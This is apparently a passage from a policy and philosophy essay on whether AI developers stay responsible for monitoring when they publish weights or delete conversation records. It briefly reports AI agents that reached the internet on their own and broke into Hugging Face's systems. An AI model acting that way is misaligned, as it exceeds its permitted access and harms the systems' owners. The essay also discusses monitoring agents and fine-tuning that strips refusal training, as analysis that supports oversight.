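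If Yampolskiy is right, developers have no duty to monitor perfectly, because "ought implies can". But they still have a duty to take reasonable steps, which is all that negligence law requires. A lifeguard who leaves the beach can't defend himself by saying that no lifeguard can prevent every drowning. Yampolskiy's claim is also about predicting what a system will do, whereas OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by noticing what its agents were already doing. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, which left enough time for people to react.

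Published guidance gives some idea of what monitoring is reasonable. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency that also advises on cybersecurity, told organisations that use AI agents to monitor them throughout their tasks. It suggested live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and results, and a way to halt the agent. The advice came out after the Hugging Face attack and does not specifically address developers, so it isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI was careless. But a company that creates agents should be able to do at least as much as we could reasonably ask of an organisation that rents them.

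Yampolskiy's point about speed will become more important if agents get faster. If the agents had needed ten minutes instead of three days, a rule that gives staff half an hour to check an alarm would have been useless. OpenAI would have needed the automatic shutdown that it has so far only set as a goal. A developer without a working automatic shutdown can still decline to run such agents anywhere they might reach other people's computers.

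## Open weights and unlogged services: when the developer has made itself unable to look

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it had kept records of its agents' runs and could search them. A developer that deleted its records every evening would have missed the breach, and so would one whose model ran on other people's computers. If "ought implies can" removes a duty whenever somebody lacks the ability to fulfill it, both developers seem to be fully excused. The easiest way for a developer to escape a duty to monitor would then be to make monitoring impossible.

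### What the developer can still see

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them within a day. One is a dentist who uses the model to sort her appointments. Another is a fraudster who trains it further on old scam letters. The developer receives no prompts, replies or alarms from either. It can test its own copy, read what people publish about the model, and answer anyone who writes to it. If it later finds a dangerous fault, it can release a corrected version, but it can't remove the old one from the fraudster's computer.

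A developer that offers zero data retention can still run classifiers on messages as they arrive. It also knows who its customers are and roughly how much each uses the model, because it has to bill them. If the contract allows, it could even count how often each customer's messages trigger a classifier without keeping the text. But if researchers discover in June that a harmless-looking phrase is part of a new kind of attack, the developer can only watch for the phrase from then on and can't find out who used it in May.

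It also has trouble with a danger that somebody spreads over time. Suppose a criminal divides a forbidden request among ten separate conversations, and the classifier has a 5 per cent chance of flagging each one. If those chances are independent, all ten conversations get through about 60 per cent of the time:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Staff who could read the ten conversations together might recognise the plan at once.

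Publishing weights is permanent, but a developer that offers zero data retention could start keeping records tomorrow. Only its promise to customers stops it. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) defends "ought implies can", but counts people as able to do something if they have the skill, physical capacity, knowledge and opportunity, even if it would be unreasonable to expect them to do it. By that definition, the developer can keep records. It may have an excellent reason not to, but it has to defend that reason instead of claiming that it can't. The only text it is truly unable to look at is text it has already deleted.

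### Promises that nobody can keep any more

*Promessas impossíveis, situações de conflito moral e o princípio deve implica pode* (Ruffino, 1998) quotes and answers two cases that the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used in 1984 to attack "ought implies can". In one, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer arrive in time. If "ought" implies "can", Adams has had no duty to meet Brown since five. But if Adams phones at six, Brown would naturally tell him that he ought to be there, even if Brown knows that he can't be.

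In the other case, Adams knows when he makes the promise that he will have no car, so he could never have kept it. Sinnott-Armstrong thought Adams still owes an excuse for breaking the promise, not just for making it.

Ruffino replies that Brown's "ought" changes its meaning once it is too late for Adams to set out. Until then Brown is using it to state a duty, and afterwards to condemn Adams for having failed to keep himself able to come. Ruffino argues that the promise Adams made without having a car was wrong from the start, because he raised hopes that he knew he would disappoint. On this account, nobody ever has a duty to do the impossible.

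Vranas reaches a similar conclusion about a student who promised a paper by 9 a.m. and went to the cinema instead. At 8.57 the student says that he can't hand in a paper, so he has no duty to. His professor objects that this principle "would make a joke of morality", because people could get rid of any duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. Vranas answers that the duty expires when the inability begins, but that new duties usually replace it.

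He supports this with the example of a rare book. You promised to return a friend's book by nine this morning, but you lost it abroad. At 8.30 you can buy the only other copy at a price you can easily afford, and your friend would be almost as happy with it. Clearly you ought to buy it. But if the original duty were still in force, you would have a duty to deliver both copies, which is absurd.

The example is convincing, but it depends on there being another copy to buy. A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a warning and a corrected version. These help the dentist but don't stop the fraudster, who prefers the faulty version. Vranas's student has no good substitute either, because his professor has to submit the grades at ten and a late paper would be useless. Before giving up an ability, a developer should therefore ask whether it will have a good substitute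 if something goes wrong.

### What people say about self-inflicted inability

In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2016) tested what ordinary people think about such cases. Participants read that Adams had promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11.45. Participants then rated, from −50 to 50, whether they agreed that at 11.45 it was "still true" that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon.

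In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) asked participants whether Adams ought to do something he could not do. When the car had broken down, 68 per cent denied that he ought to. When Adams had stayed at home, 60 per cent agreed that he ought to. Each participant read both versions, and the order made no difference. In a third experiment, participants again said that somebody ought to do the impossible only if he had a moral obligation to do it and was to blame for being unable to.

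Henne and colleagues conclude that the meanings of the words do not make "ought" imply "can". Competent speakers won't call Pat a bachelor if they know that Pat is not male, because being male is part of what "bachelor" means, but many will say that Adams ought to be at lunch even when they know that he can't be. One participant wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

In a second experiment, the breakdown was never the man's fault. Participants' "ought" ratings correlated with how much they blamed him but not with whether they thought he could keep his promise. Among those who accepted that he could not keep it, the correlation with blame was only 0.24, so blame accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in their ratings (0.24 squared).

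Small changes of wording can also have large effects in this kind of research. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) found that people attribute duties regardless of ability, even to the blameless. In one of their stories, Walter promises to collect a friend from the airport but becomes physically unable to, and 80 per cent of participants chose the statement that he was obligated but not able. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) suspected that participants were just summarising the story, which begins with a promise and ends with an accident. When they repeated the experiment, 88 per cent chose the same statement, but only 5 per cent did when it was changed to "obligated, even if" he is unable. In a clearer version of the experiment, 126 of 127 participants said that Walter no longer had the duty.

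They also tried a case much like Singer's pond, in which a child is drowning and sudden paralysis prevents the only person nearby from helping. Seventy-three per cent of participants said he had no obligation to save her. About half of the others seem to have thought he was merely frightened and could overcome his fear.

Kurthy and colleagues ran no experiments on self-inflicted inability. They suggest that people may have misread the story about lunch, because it is odd for Adams to abandon a friend without telling him. They also reanalysed the third experiment by Chituc and colleagues and found that, among participants who accepted the inability, "ought" ratings did correlate with "can" ratings (0.32). But they accept that self-inflicted inability may be an exception to the usual link between duty and ability, and they call the wider question far from settled.

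Sixty per cent is a modest majority, and only half of the participants gave such an answer to a similar story in the third experiment. Some may have meant to criticise what Adams did earlier, as Ruffino thinks Brown did, although the words "still true" at 11.45 make that reading less natural. The results are fairly good evidence that many people won't accept an excuse that somebody has created for himself, but much weaker evidence about what anybody owes.

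The story also gives Adams a bad reason. If he had stopped to help an injured cyclist, he would still have chosen to miss lunch, but few people would blame him. A developer that deletes hospital patients' conversations to protect them is closer to this case, and the experiments didn't test any like it.

### Blame for not knowing

*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) argues that both sides are right, because whether "ought" implies "can" depends on the conversation. It does when people are deciding what to do, since it makes no sense to deliberate about something impossible. When they are assigning blame, inability excuses only those who aren't to blame for it. When they are describing an ideal, ability doesn't matter. So a developer that has published a dangerous model can correctly say that there is no point in telling it to monitor the copies, and its critics can still correctly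 blame it for the harm that monitoring would have prevented.

Bradley bases the exception on a principle about consequences. If a person's action foreseeably causes one event, which foreseeably causes another, the person is responsible for both. The student's trip to the cinema left him unable to write the paper, so he failed to hand it in. Similarly, a developer that publishes weights will be unable to monitor the copies, and some harm may go undetected as a result. The developer can always foresee the loss of monitoring, but whether it can foresee serious harm depends on the model, since a program that can break into computers is dangerous and one that corrects spelling mostly isn't.

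Losing control of a model is not always the developer's fault. Bradley discusses Aurelia, who has a good excuse because she can't save a drowning man without being attacked by sharks. If thieves copy a model's weights despite excellent security, the developer has a similar excuse, but if it left the weights on a badly protected server, it is closer to the student.

A developer may also fail to foresee a harm because it never looked for it. It is to blame for its ignorance if it should have found out. Bradley notes that philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible for effects that they should have foreseen but didn't. For AI developers, it helps to ask whether they knew that they were ignorant. A developer that skips a test for dangerous advice on poisons may not know what its model would write, but it knows that it hasn't checked. The designers of the Silver Bridge, by contrast,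 had no such warning about the corrosion that destroyed it.

Suppose two developers skip the same test and publish their weights. One model does no harm, and the other helps somebody poison a neighbour. The developers took the same risk with the same information, so it seems unfair to think much worse of one than the other. Under negligence law, only the second developer would have to pay damages. A regulator could penalise both for skipping the test, which seems better than waiting for an injury that nobody may ever trace to the model.

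### Duties at the moment of release

If the duty to monitor survives the release, the developer violates it every day that people use the copies. Otherwise, the developer did one wrong thing, on the day it published. The difference matters little in practice, because the developer can't monitor copies it can't reach. On both views, it has to justify the decision to release. With zero data retention, it makes a similar decision for every new customer and every new model. It might reasonably offer the arrangement to a hospital it knows well and refuse it to a stranger who opened an account yesterday.

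Giving up monitoring greatly increases the value of testing. Suppose that a model has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault that does $10,000 of harm a day. If the developer runs the model itself and corrects the fault within ten days, the expected harm is

0.02 × 10 × $10,000 = $2,000

If it publishes the weights and people go on using faulty copies for 1,000 days, the expected harm is

0.02 × 1,000 × $10,000 = $200,000

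Under the Hand formula, the developer should spend up to $1,000 on a test with an even chance of finding the fault before release if the model runs on its own servers, and up to $100,000 if the weights are open. So a developer that avoids the cost of monitoring by releasing the weights may be obliged to spend a hundred times as much on testing.

The tests also have to allow for what other people will do to the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines the risks from "downstream developers", who modify somebody else's model, for example by training it further. A developer might train its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer might override that training. It is therefore not very reassuring if an open-weight model refuses 99 of 100 such requests on the day of release. The developer should try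 to remove the refusals itself and measure what the model can do without them. It can't predict every modification, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, but it can try the cheap and obvious ones.

A developer can also monitor a model before giving up the ability to do so. It could run the model on its own servers for six months, watch what goes wrong, and publish the weights only if the results are good. This would reveal many ordinary faults while the developer could still correct them for everybody, though it could miss misuse by criminals who wait for the weights.

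After the release, the developer depends on outsiders to tell it about harm. It needs an address for reports, staff who read them promptly, and a way to warn the companies that use the model. The slow response to OpenAI's email about the Medicare flaw showed that an address alone is not enough. The developer should keep all three in place for as long as many people use the model, which may be long after the model stops earning it money.

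The developer should also record which dangers it found, which it decided to accept, and why. Otherwise it can claim later that nobody could have known. It should accept only risks it would tolerate for years, because people may find better ways to modify the model and the developer won't be able to undo the release.

### Good reasons for not being able to look

Privacy is the main argument for zero data retention. A lawyer may want help with a document that contains a client's confession. If the developer keeps no copy, reviewers can't read it later, thieves can't steal it from the developer, and courts can't order the developer to hand it over. But deleting conversations can also destroy evidence. If OpenAI had deleted Van Rootselaar's conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case, Judge Corley could not have ordered their release, and the victims would have lost some of their most important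 evidence.

Open weights let researchers who would never get access to a company's servers examine the model's internal activations and look for faults that the company's staff missed. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, but far more people can inspect the model itself. However, the developer could instead give the weights to selected researchers under a contract, so this argument doesn't by itself justify giving them to everyone.

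Competition is a better argument for publishing weights widely. Williams and colleagues point out that companies that build large models probably lack the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt them to every field. With open weights, a small firm that understands dentistry can build a tool for dentists without asking anyone's permission or worrying that its supplier will double the price. This seems a sufficient reason to publish a model whose worst likely misuse is mild, but it is not a good reason to publish one that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

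Unlike these other reasons, protection from surveillance requires the developer to be unable to look. A government may force a developer to break even a sincere promise never to read a dissident's conversations. If the dissident runs the model on her own laptop, the developer has no conversations to hand over. Apple abandoned its plan to scan photographs partly because of a similar worry about what the tool might later make possible.

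A developer can easily use any of these reasons as a pretext, since it is hard to sue a company over warning signs it never saw. It helps to look at who asked for the change and what the developer did to replace the lost monitoring. If hospitals ask for zero data retention and the developer strengthens its live classifiers to compensate, the privacy argument is believable. It is less believable if the developer deletes everybody's records a week after losing a lawsuit and changes nothing else.

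### The comparison with encrypted messages

Encrypted messaging services also deliberately give up the ability to see what their users send. EU legislators have accepted this for now by leaving end-to-end encrypted services out of the temporary law on voluntary scanning. An AI developer might ask why it should owe more monitoring than these services do.

| Can the company... | Open weights | Zero data retention | Encrypted messages |
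|---|---|---|---|
| check the content as it passes? | No | Yes | No |
| read it later? | No | No | Only if a user supplies it |
| stop serving a dangerous user? | No | Yes | Yes |
| regain the ability to look? | Only with a new model | Yes, for new text | Yes, if it redesigns the service |

The comparison works well for users' messages, since people have much the same interest in privacy when writing to a chatbot as to a friend, but it works badly for the replies, because the developer's own model writes them. A post office can deliver sealed letters without being responsible for their contents, but that doesn't entitle a bank to let its own advisers send sealed letters to customers without ever checking the advice.

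Encrypted messages also have a human recipient, who can show a threat to the police or report it to the company. When a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, that user may be the only person who sees the conversation.

A developer that runs its own model can protect privacy without giving up all its checks. It has to process a message to answer it, so it can automatically check the message and the reply, then delete both. The comparison with encryption therefore supports deleting conversations, but it is a poor argument for switching off the classifiers. Developers can't make this compromise with open weights, which is another reason to be more careful about publishing them.

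### When somebody else takes over the model

When a developer gives up monitoring, it matters whether somebody else can take over. Lange holds that whoever has the relevant control owes duties to users, and that several companies can share these duties. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model, turns it into a companion app and runs it on its own servers. By Lange's reasoning, that firm owes users a duty to find out whether the app is harming them. He leaves open who, if anyone, owes this duty to a person who runs the model alone at home.

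The firm can do its job properly only if it knows enough about the model. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may lack the access or information they need to identify risks, while the original developer can't predict everything others will build. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give certain users information and documentation about those models.

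Under the Act, such models can also be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", which implies that anyone who modifies one may take on a developer's duties. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not clear enough when this would happen, and that the EU's AI Office expected it to cover very few downstream developers. So most people who modify an open-weight model probably do not have these duties. If a model with public weights falls under Article 55, its original developer will have to rely mainly on outside reports to learn of serious incidents.

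Williams and colleagues compare three policies:

- Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test modified models and report incidents. But these developers range from individuals to large corporations, and the burden could be heaviest for small ones.
- Governments could require the original developers to add safeguards and limit modifications. Developers might then become too restrictive, and regulators might be unable to step in if the safeguards failed.
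- Governments could add no new regulation, and instead issue voluntary guidance or clarify how injury law applies. This may not be enough to control the risks.

They recommend voluntary guidance, along with duties on the original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would also place targeted duties on downstream developers who can still raise the danger to an unacceptable level.

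This combination makes sense for models that the original developer still runs, because the developer can refuse a modification or close an account. With open weights, the developer has to do nearly all of its part before release. It can forbid dangerous changes in the licence, but it won't know when somebody makes them on their own computer. Duties on downstream developers would work best for firms that offer a modified model to the public, since these firms have customers, servers and an address where a regulator can find them. Such duties would do little about the fraudster writing scam letters, who is unlikely to test his model or report it to anyone.
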